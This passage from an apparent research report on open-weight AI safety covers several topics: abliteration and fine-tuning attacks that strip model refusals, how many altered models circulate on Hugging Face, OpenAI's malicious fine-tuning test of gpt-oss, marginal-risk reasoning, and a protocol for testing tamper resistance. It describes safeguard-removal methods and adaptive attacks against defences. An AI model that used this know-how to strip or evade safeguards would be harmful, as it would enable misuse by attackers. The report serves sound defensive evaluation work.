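Accidental loss is easier to deal with than an attack because the person who causes it usually wants the safeguard back. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data, the share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples did no better. Han and Takahashi repaired models that had already lost safety by making a small correction to the weights, which they computed once from the original chat model and applied to all its descendants. The correction raised the Llama models' safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost. On the Qwen models, the trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper.

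A company that tests its model again can therefore often recover at least part of what the model lost. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know there is anything to test for.

### Deliberate removal

Abliteration, a popular way to remove safeguards deliberately, involves no fine-tuning, so resistance to fine-tuning alone may not prevent it. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration edits the model's weights to disable that part. On Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, abliterated models outnumber those altered in other ways, according to a US counterterrorism research consortium cited in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

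Removing safeguards also takes little skill now. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's developer said that Gemma 4's safeguards were removed less than 90 minutes after Google released the model.

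In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2025 talk, found about 7,000 by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". These counts use different definitions, so the lower 2026 figure is not evidence of a decline. Michigan Public's figures are more informative because they cover only abliterated models, which rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

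A tag records what the uploader says about a model, and nobody has to verify it. In Han and Takahashi's audit, the Llama model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed was only 1.9 points less safe than the original. The Qwen programming model, which nobody had presented as unsafe, had lost seven times as much safety. A count of tags therefore includes some failed removals and misses models that lost their safeguards by accident. It may also count one altered model several times, because people often publish the same model in several compressed versions. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* took a more direct approach, examining 8,608 repositories to identify altered models and then testing a selection of them on unsafe prompts.

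Download figures are even harder to interpret. The developer of the removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models may account for most of the total. One person can download a model many times, and automated programs download models too. The total doesn't show how many people ran the models or what they asked them.

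### Known uses and harms

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find and examine these images, but a conversation with a text model on someone's own computer usually leaves nothing for outsiders to find. The gap in harm between image and text models may therefore be smaller than the evidence suggests. The image cases also provide little evidence about resistance to fine-tuning in chat models, because image models have different safeguards.

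For text models, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a tool for removing safeguards. Neither account shows that the model gave correct information or that a crime followed. The same article notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards in place to plan mass violence, so even a confirmed case would not show how much removing the safeguards had contributed.

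Capability tests give a better idea of what altered models could do. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's September 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. These results make the model a serious tool for an attacker, but they don't measure how many attackers use it.

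People also have good reasons to want these models. Security researchers use them to look for vulnerabilities, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of the removal tool says most demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*), but outsiders can't check this because most use is private. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues in the same article that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Arditi would prefer that users could customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

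### One removal can serve many users

The case for making safeguards expensive to remove usually treats each would-be misuser as someone who has to pay that cost. If people share altered models, only the first one does. Let $R$ be the cost of removing a safeguard, $d$ the cost of finding and running a finished copy, and $B$ the most that anyone willing to publish such a copy would spend on making it. Once someone has had time to make the copy, the cost to a casual user is roughly

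$$c_{\text{user}} = \begin{cases} \min(R, d) & \text{if } R \le B,\\ R & \text{if } R > B. \end{cases}$$

As an invented example, suppose that $B$ is $2,000 and a copy costs $5 to find and run. A defence that raises $R$ from $50 to $1,500 is thirty times as good in a laboratory test, but a casual user still pays $5. If the defence raises $R$ to $2,500, nobody publishes a copy and the user's cost rises to $2,500. Nobody has measured $B$, which depends on the most willing publisher. That could be a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge or opposes the restrictions on principle. It could also be a business, which with 500 subscribers at $20 a month would take in $10,000 a month, enough to pay for a fairly expensive removal.

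Stokel-Walker quotes the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, who accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and mass distribution. The formula supports this distinction. A ready-made copy is only a convenience for someone who can afford $R$, but it gives someone without the skill or money a model they couldn't otherwise have had. Sharing therefore weakens fine-tuning resistance most against casual users, the group that resistance would otherwise be best at stopping.

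The first remover's cost still matters in some cases, even when it is below $B$. It can delay the first altered copy, and a delay of six months would be far more useful than one of 90 minutes. Someone must also pay it again for each new model, and a volunteer who would spend $1,000 once may not do so for every release. A company's own fine-tuned model may interest so few people that nobody ever makes an altered copy of it.

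Sharing a copy saves other people the work on one model, while sharing a tool lowers $R$ for every model on which it works, including future ones. A defence that defeats the existing tool would raise $R$ again, but only until someone updates the tool.

### Can anything slow the spread of copies?

A hosting platform can raise $d$ by making altered models harder to find. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily give it any of those purposes, so it's unclear whether the policy forbids most altered models. In early October 2026, the platform took down one model whose uploader had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment. An uploader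 can easily evade a rule that depends on a model's description by publishing the same weights with a more cautious description.

A stricter policy could still stop some casual users, particularly those who don't know where else to look. It wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and the developer of the removal tool is working to keep it available if platforms start removing abliterated models. The site that hosts the tool's code told the Financial Times that it does not ban code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. A ban on altered models would also affect the security researchers who use them.

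The most capable models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, a model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap laptop, while one with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes. But users don't have to run a model themselves. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that provides access to altered models over the internet, including a version of GLM-5.3.

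A paid service restores some of the control that the original developer gave up, because the company running the model can keep logs and block requests. It also gives regulators a company to deal with. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports that one such service does not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, although it openly offers help with offensive hacking. The outlet adds that no US federal policy at the time required developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

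Poor-quality copies may also deter people, but probably not for long. A casual user can't easily tell whether a removal worked, whether it damaged the model, or whether the uploader added something malicious. Casper and colleagues warn that repeated modification and redistribution make it easier for a single person to introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. However, Hossain and colleagues removed refusals from every model they tested while limiting the loss of general ability to 10%, and users can try several copies or follow other people's recommendations.

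The barrier is probably strongest when the original developer has filtered out dangerous knowledge. Abliteration can't restore that knowledge, and the hobbyists who remove refusals may lack both the expertise and the desire to teach it to the model. Someone who restores it to build a biological weapon has good reason to keep the model secret. The first to publish a restored model may therefore be someone with no harmful purpose, such as a virology department that shares its fine-tuned version with colleagues.

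## Worst-case fine-tuning tests before release

People often remove an open-weight model's refusals within hours of its release. The developer can do the same before release and test what the altered model can do. This worst-case test measures how dangerous the model would be on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards, while tests of fine-tuning resistance measure how much work it takes to remove them.

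Tests of fine-tuning resistance and worst-case fine-tuning tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose it costs fifty cents to strip the refusals from a small model, which then finds the mistake in only 10% of faulty laboratory protocols. A larger model costs $20,000 to strip and then finds the mistake in 60%, more than most specialists do. The larger model has much better fine-tuning resistance, but the small one poses less risk of helping someone make biological weapons, because an attacker gains very little by stripping it. One attacker with $20,000 could strip the larger model and share it with everyone. The ease of removing the small model's refusals would still matter for misuse that takes little expertise, such as writing abusive messages.

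A worst-case test estimates $H^{*}(m)$, the greatest harm that an attacker with a fixed budget can cause using model $m$. As in tests of resistance, weak attacks make the model look safer than it is, here because they understate its capabilities.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and their colleagues called the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far larger than in most studies of resistance, where an attack may cost $50.

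The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For the biology version, the team also trained the model to search the web and gave it a mixture of public and internal biology datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

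The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The model could use a command line and a web browser, but the team blocked sites that contained the solutions.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The biology version did well on knowledge questions but worse on practical troubleshooting. The first expert score in the table is an approximate baseline, and the others are 80th-percentile scores, which about a fifth of the experts exceeded.

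| Biology test | Expert mark | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---|
| Long written answers on creating biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | above |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below |

OpenAI compared this fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. In the research paper, gpt-oss was one point ahead on the test of hands-on knowledge and behind on the other three tests. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 leads on all four. The scores aren't exactly comparable because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one.

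The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in the comparison, though not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On the long written answers, the differences between the open models were within the margin of error. gpt-oss was clearly better only on TroubleshootingBench, where it had also been clearly better before the malicious fine-tuning. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

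The extra training did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser didn't help much either, since the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time.

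The team also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and tested two ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but none of these added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws could perhaps tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

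### What the results contributed to the release decision

OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below that level. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning and concluded that gpt-oss was also below it in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says this finding and the comparison with other open models contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

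This reasoning depends on o3 being rated correctly. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so the rating depended heavily on it. The test has only 108 questions, so a score of around 40% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. At METR's urging, OpenAI checked ProtocolQA further, found that an earlier version had overestimated the models, and reran all of them on a corrected version.

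METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so outsiders can read the scores but can't tell how close the model came to those thresholds.

The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up heavily retrained the model for its own purposes and then published the result for others to build on.

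OpenAI acknowledges that it may not have found the model's full capability. It used a fairly small set of fine-tuning data and simple tools. It also did not train the model on the weapons-related documents it had filtered out of the original training data. Reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses what it knows, but it is a poor way to teach thousands of missing facts. An attacker who had those documents might have raised the model's capability further than OpenAI did.

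### Inkling and other releases in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company made "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do in weapons-related fields and hacking once its safeguards were gone. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a longer account the company published two weeks later, describes a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities, along with internal tests and outside testing by four organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

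This conclusion is much harder to check than OpenAI's, because neither document gives scores for the altered versions. The model card also describes only the removal of refusals, which was just the first step in OpenAI's method. A model that has only stopped refusing may be much less capable than it would be after months of specialist training.

The company did consider how easy the model would be to use, which OpenAI's scores left out. It asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful capability more accessible even if the capability was not new. The model's size makes it harder to use, because even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, which rules out most hobbyists unless they rent the hardware.

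*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents a Swiss open-weight model, also tested versions without refusals. Every test that assumed a malicious user included an abliterated copy alongside the version planned for release. These tests covered five languages, and the report on them informed the decision on whether to release the model. Three outside bodies also got early access, including the Swiss government's laboratory for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Abliteration doesn't teach a model anything, so this test too is milder than OpenAI's.

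Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on many tests, but its biology assessment doesn't describe any version with refusals removed or with extra training in biology. The omission probably makes little difference to the knowledge tests, where Beam rarely refused. It could matter more for the trial in which 20 people without a scientific education spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus.

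Participants using Beam averaged 0.4 points, and those using Kimi K3, a rival open model, averaged 6.6. Reflection AI treats this as slight evidence that Beam is relatively safe. It acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and that one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the 12 other models refused 35.9% or less. Beam's lower average in the trial may therefore be partly due to refusals, which an attacker could remove.

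Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, supports worst-case tests in principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls testing capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also describes how Z.AI gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then gave other users access over the internet, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It doesn't specify whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

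### Marginal risk

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all justified their releases partly by marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what people can already do with existing ones. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of open-weight models already available, one way to write it is

$$\Delta(m) = H^{*}(m) - \max_{o\,\in\,\mathcal{O}} H^{*}(o).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or less, withholding the model keeps nothing new from attackers and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Attackers' ability to substitute another model weakens the case for resistance, but it also supports release.

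To calculate $\Delta$ properly, a developer would have to put every rival model through the same malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked the capacity. It compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that had received no such training and mostly had no browser, so it probably overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added, which is safer than underestimating it. Comparing models as released can underestimate the added risk, because a new model that refuses more than its rivals will look less dangerous relative to them than it would after an attacker had removed the refusals from all of them.

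The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model finds 30% of the errors in a set of protocols, and developers consider any release acceptable if it adds no more than three percentage points. After seven such releases, the best model could be at 51%, although every developer followed the rule. OpenAI itself warns that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large jump.

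The comparison can also change while a developer is still testing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found gpt-oss generally ahead. Other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which performed well enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out, even though it had not become any safer.

By November 2026 the baseline was much higher. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, above the expert reference score of 31%. Beam scored highest, 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model causes no material change relative to comparable open models. Under that definition, a very dangerous model could count as Limited if comparable open models were about as dangerous.

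None of this makes marginal risk a useless measure. A developer that withheld Beam because of a 0.3-point lead would have achieved little. But the rule needs a second condition, an absolute limit $T$ that no model may exceed whatever its rivals can do:

$$\Delta(m) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H^{*}(m) \le T.$$

Under an absolute limit, the first developer to reach $T$ would have to hold back a model only slightly better than those already available, while less careful competitors might keep releasing theirs. The limit would probably have to apply to all developers to have much effect.

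### The safety gap

A developer who tests only the released version of a model can badly underestimate what it could do. The safety gap is the size of that mistake, the difference between a model's dangerous capability without its safeguards and with them:

$$G(m) = H_m(\text{safeguards removed}) - H_m(\text{safeguards intact}).$$

In the gpt-oss study, the gap between the released and fine-tuned versions' scores was much larger for biology than for hacking. The released version scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%, a gap of more than 20 points. For hacking there was almost no gap, because the released version had never refused.

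Tse and colleagues point to evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. In experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, removing the safeguards increased dangerous capability much more in the larger models. This is probably because refusal training can bring any model's visible capability close to zero, so the gap is roughly the model's full capability, which is greater in larger models. An ordinary test of the released version therefore becomes more misleading as models improve, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before they decide how large a model to train.

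For a release decision, however, the first term in the formula matters most, because the gap does not measure danger. A highly capable model with no safeguards has a gap of zero, and so does a harmless one. A developer could also widen the gap by improving the model's refusals, without making the model more dangerous.

A defence such as SpecDef can make that term harder to measure, as it can with any fine-tuning test. Unlike outsiders, the developer can run the worst-case test on a copy of the model saved before the defence was added.

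### When a model fails the test

A worst-case test is only useful if the developer can act on a bad result. The most convenient remedy would be to delete the dangerous capability from the finished model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a method that could remove a capability after a test had flagged it, withstand fine-tuning and abliteration, and leave related useful skills intact. The researchers tried unlearning and methods that locate a capability within the model, using factual recall and code execution as harmless stand-ins. None of the methods met all three requirements.

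That leaves more expensive choices. The developer can retrain the model on filtered data, keep the weights private and offer access over the internet, or wait until rivals have comparable models or defences have improved. All of these are easier before it has announced a release date. If the test takes place in the last two weeks before launch, the developer will be under great pressure to release the model whatever the result. Testing intermediate versions during training would give it more time to respond.

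### What official bodies ask for

Official recommendations on open-weight models cover modification after release in varying detail. A literature survey by Casper and colleagues lists a 2025 overview by the UK AI Security Institute that covers tampering tests and staged release. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations. These measures could help downstream users, but they don't specify how hard a developer should attack its own model before release.

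A United Nations scientific panel has called for shared risk thresholds, but Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set any specifically for open-weight models. They argue that such thresholds should be stricter than those for closed models because the developer can't add protection later. They also distinguish four kinds of user, from people who only run ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.

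A developer's best attack on its own model shows that the model can be at least that dangerous. The result is an upper limit only for attackers who are no more skilled, persistent or well supplied with data than the developer's team, so Tse and colleagues slightly overstate what simulated tampering can do when they describe it as a way to get a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that it is often unclear how testers carried out misuse tests, which makes it hard to tell how good the team was.

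### How results age

The tools for exploiting a released model improve even though its weights stay the same. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands, abandoning promising approaches and mishandling its tools. Better software around the model might correct some of these faults without further training, and OpenAI cites earlier work in which more elaborate set-ups, with several cooperating agents, improved results. Attackers can also use newer models to write better training examples than OpenAI had in 2025.

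Attacks also get cheaper over time. If Epoch AI's estimates of progress hold, malicious fine-tuning that costs $1 million in computing today would cost about $510,000 in two years with better hardware alone, and about $57,000 if better algorithms also reduced the cost. So if a model is tested in 2025 against an attack that only a rich attacker could afford, a fairly ordinary attacker may be able to afford the same attack two years later.

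The danger can also fall over time, because software companies repair known flaws and laboratories that make DNA to order can improve their screening. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model held back today can therefore become less risky. This makes waiting more attractive than it would seem from a single test result. A developer that waits can still release the model next year, but if it releases now and gets a worse result next year, it can only warn people. The developer should therefore leave a margin between the test result and its limit, though nobody has worked out how large it should be.

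Releasing a model in stages gives a developer some evidence of how well the model's safety will hold up over time before it irreversibly publishes the weights. Thinking Machines Lab suggests first giving a limited group online access, then opening access more widely, and possibly publishing the weights later. Before publishing them, a company can offer fine-tuning on its own computers, as Thinking Machines Lab does through its Tinker service. Outsiders can then train the model with their own data and methods, and may find attacks the company's team missed, while the company can still monitor them and withdraw access.

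## A fair protocol for testing fine-tuning resistance

A test of fine-tuning resistance must be hard enough to expose a weak defence but limited enough that a good one can pass. Researchers have no standard procedure for this. Casper and colleagues point out that existing test suites cover only part of what an attacker could do, which makes their results difficult to compare or trust. But people who have re-tested earlier defences have recommended most of the steps a fair protocol would need.

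### The claim and the budget

Before the first attack, the developer should write down which behaviour or knowledge the safeguard suppresses, what kinds of tampering it should withstand, and what score would count as a break. Otherwise, someone could look at the results and then choose a threshold that the model meets. Qi and colleagues recommend stating a threat model (a description of the attacker's aims, tools and limits) because no team can try every possible change to a model's weights.

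The next step is to limit the attacker's resources, and the choice of unit can determine how good a defence looks. Sakamoto and colleagues, for example, designed their lock so that the model runs at close to normal speed for users, while an attacker needs far more computing for each training step. A tester who counted only steps would miss much of that effect. Filtering leaves the computing per step unchanged, but the attacker has to find more data. The budget should therefore limit data, attempts and skill as well as chip-hours. Testers should also record where the data came from, how many hours they worked and which AI tools they used.

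The budget should also include failed attempts. Suppose testers try 200 combinations of settings at $7 each and one of them works. Finding the attack costs $1,400 in computing, but anyone who later reads about the working settings can repeat it for $7, so the testers should report both figures.

### Three tracks

A fair protocol needs separate tests for a company that fine-tunes a model into a study aid and a team that wants to strip a model's safeguards. TamperBench (Hossain et al.) already separates harmless, malicious and weakened attacks. The limits in this table are only examples.

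| Track | Whom it represents | Example limits | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless customisation | A company adapting the model for a product | 100 typical jobs, recommended settings, one run each | Share of jobs that break the safeguard |
| Low-effort removal | Someone who tries a standard tool and gives up if it fails | $50, public data, default settings, five attempts | Share of such attempts that succeed |
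| Determined attack | A skilled team that keeps trying | $10,000 of computing, specialist data, at least 200 runs, two months | The most harmful model that is still useful |

For the harmless track, testers should sample from the fine-tuning jobs users actually run, instead of searching for the most damaging ones. If 3 of 100 jobs break the safeguard, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. That range assumes 100 different jobs. Eighty runs on the same dataset with slightly different settings are closer to one job than to 80. Qi and colleagues found this problem in TAR's average over 28 attacks.

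The low-effort track should include abliteration and any other popular tool, even if the developer claims only resistance to fine-tuning. A casual user will choose the easiest method, whether or not it counts as fine-tuning. Testers can report the results for methods other than fine-tuning separately.

### Two controls

Testers should also run every attack on an undefended copy of the model, with the same data and the same amount of searching. Otherwise a low score after the attack might only mean that the attack was weak. The control can also show that a defence did nothing, even when the defended model's score alone might look like partial protection. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with StrongREJECT scores between 0.515 and 0.527,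 compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The other control is a model that never learned the material, which shows how much a model can learn from the attack itself. Suppose an unlearned model and a never-taught model both start at 25% on WMDP-Bio, and the same attack raises the unlearned model to 60% and the never-taught model to 52%. Most of the unlearned model's gain could then be new learning, and only the eight-point difference is evidence that the old knowledge survived. Where no never-taught model exists, testers can instead use Deeb and Roger's method of fine-tuning on some facts and testing on unrelated ones.

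### Searching for the strongest attack

A sweep needs to cover a wide range of training settings. In TamperBench, the learning rate varies by a factor of 1,000, runs last from 16 to 1,024 steps, and the prompt format also varies. Testers should also use a standard training program, since Qi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more consistently with one than with the defenders' own code.

Even a developer's choice between sets of weights that give the same answers can affect the result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) multiplied some of a model's weights and divided others to compensate, so that its answers stayed the same but it responded differently to training. The change is similar to the one behind the SpecDef lock, and it takes one pass through part of the weight file, with no training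 and no data.

The team tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, training each on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps with three seeds. Before rescaling, the unfiltered model typically took 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on those questions and the filtered one took 150. Rescaling brought the filtered model down to 125 steps. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model to 225 steps, making it appear more resistant than the filtered one even though nobody had removed any knowledge from it.

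Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once a tester allows for this effect, but their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The runs were short and used a plain training algorithm, and on questions the models hadn't trained on, the sped-up filtered model still scored 54%, compared with 60% for the ordinary unfiltered one. A fair test would also compare the fastest version of each model. Still, the result is a good reason to try similar rewrites that take little compute on both the defended model and the controls, and to report the training algorithm, which weights the attacker changed, and how much tuning the attack received. Rosati and colleagues define resistance to a family of attacks as the time the fastest of them takes, so one overlooked rewrite can invalidate a claim of resistance.

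Luck also affects the result of a test. If each run succeeds with probability 0.2, an attacker who makes ten independent runs has a 0.89 chance of at least one success, while a tester who makes only five has a $0.8^{5}\approx 0.33$ chance of missing the attack. At the 95% confidence level, the success rate could still be as high as 45% after five runs that all fail, and 26% after ten. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

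Testers learn little about a model's resistance from running an attack with 59 random seeds if its learning rate could never work. They should first try a wide range of attack settings, then repeat the few most promising attacks many times.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack should count only if the model remains useful. TamperBench's limit, a loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, is a reasonable default, though a single test can miss some of the damage. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But scores on LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, weren't correlated with MMLU-Pro scores, so a claim about biological weapons also needs a test of ability in biology.

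Testers should compare the attacked model with both the defended model and the original one. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, an attack on a defended Llama-2 model raised its harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general accuracy from 45.1% to 53.7%. The attack had apparently repaired some of the damage the defence had done to the model's abilities.

Varying the prompts and the scoring guards against a different mistake, which is missing a forbidden ability that the model still has. Qi and colleagues suggest trying at least a few reasonable prompt formats, after one of them brought out knowledge that TAR seemed to have removed. The choice of judge matters just as much, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that it can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. In TamperBench, changes in StrongREJECT scores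 correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety tests. Testers should use at least two measures and read some of the answers themselves. Hossain and colleagues read ten per model and found that some base models were continuing the user's text instead of answering it.

Before any attack, the testers should also measure the defence's side effects by checking whether the model can still answer ordinary questions close to the forbidden subject, refuses harmless requests more often, or has become more willing to help with other kinds of harm. Harmless fine-tuning should still take about as long as it did before the defence.

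### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks described so far could be the same for every model. An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs against a particular defence, after studying how it works. The practice comes from research on adversarial examples, where small changes to known attacks kept defeating new defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, showed that some defences had only disrupted the gradients that attackers used, and the models were still easy to fool.

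Defences against prompt-based attacks have had similar trouble. The systematic review describes a set of recent defences that reported near-zero success rates for fixed attacks, but attacks that adapted to those defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Testers should get a full explanation of how the defence works, even if a developer objects that real attackers won't have one. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, and an open-weight model has no key. Attackers have the whole file, can usually read the paper that describes the method, and can experiment for years. Testers have only weeks or months, and the explanation partly makes up for the difference. Secrecy would also protect the model only until one person worked out the method and told others.

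An adaptive tester looks for the assumption a defence depends on, as Qi and colleagues did when they gave their attack on TAR a longer warm-up. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and found that each was built around limited assumptions about the attack, which concerned one of four things: a small change to the weights or activations, a short simulated attack, the model's internal representations at the time of the defence, or a link between harmful and useful training. An adaptive test can start with an attack that those assumptions don't cover.

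The best people to run these attacks don't work for the developer and gain nothing if the model passes. They need the weights, the training code and a full description of the defence. A copy of the model saved before the defence was applied would also help, because they could see exactly what the defence changed.

### Fairness to the defender

A tester can also rig the test against the safeguard. The easiest way is to set no limit on the attacker's budget, since no safeguard could pass such a test.

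Testers can also use an attack that the developer never claimed to stop. If the claim covers fine-tuning on up to 50 million tokens, a successful attack that uses 500 million tokens or abliteration does not refute it. Such results may still show that the claim is too narrow to be useful.

A subtler mistake is to teach a model new material and count it as recovered knowledge. This matters if the developer claims that unlearning removed the knowledge, because an attack that teaches it again doesn't disprove that claim. But teaching is a legitimate attack if the claim is that an attacker with $10,000 can't obtain a model that knows the subject, since the attacker gets such a model whether the knowledge was recovered or taught.

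A defence may also fail because the tester built it badly. Qi and colleagues avoided this by testing models the inventors had released, consulting the inventors about the code, and including a corrected version of TAR at its inventors' request. Hossain and colleagues had to rebuild several defences and adjusted those that did little or caused damage. One of these, SDD, had little effect at its published learning rate, so they raised the rate to 40 times that value.

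Random error can count against the defender too. Suppose 40 attacks each leave a model with a true accuracy of 30%, and the tester scores each model on 100 questions. The standard error is about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 40 will appear to score about 40% because the tester has picked the luckiest result. Scoring that model again on new questions removes this bias.

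### A curve instead of a verdict

The main result should be a recovery curve, which shows the most harmful useful model that testers could produce at each level of spending. In the notation for recovery cost, with $H(a)$ for the harm after attack $a$, $c(a)$ for its cost and $U(a)$ for the model's remaining ability,

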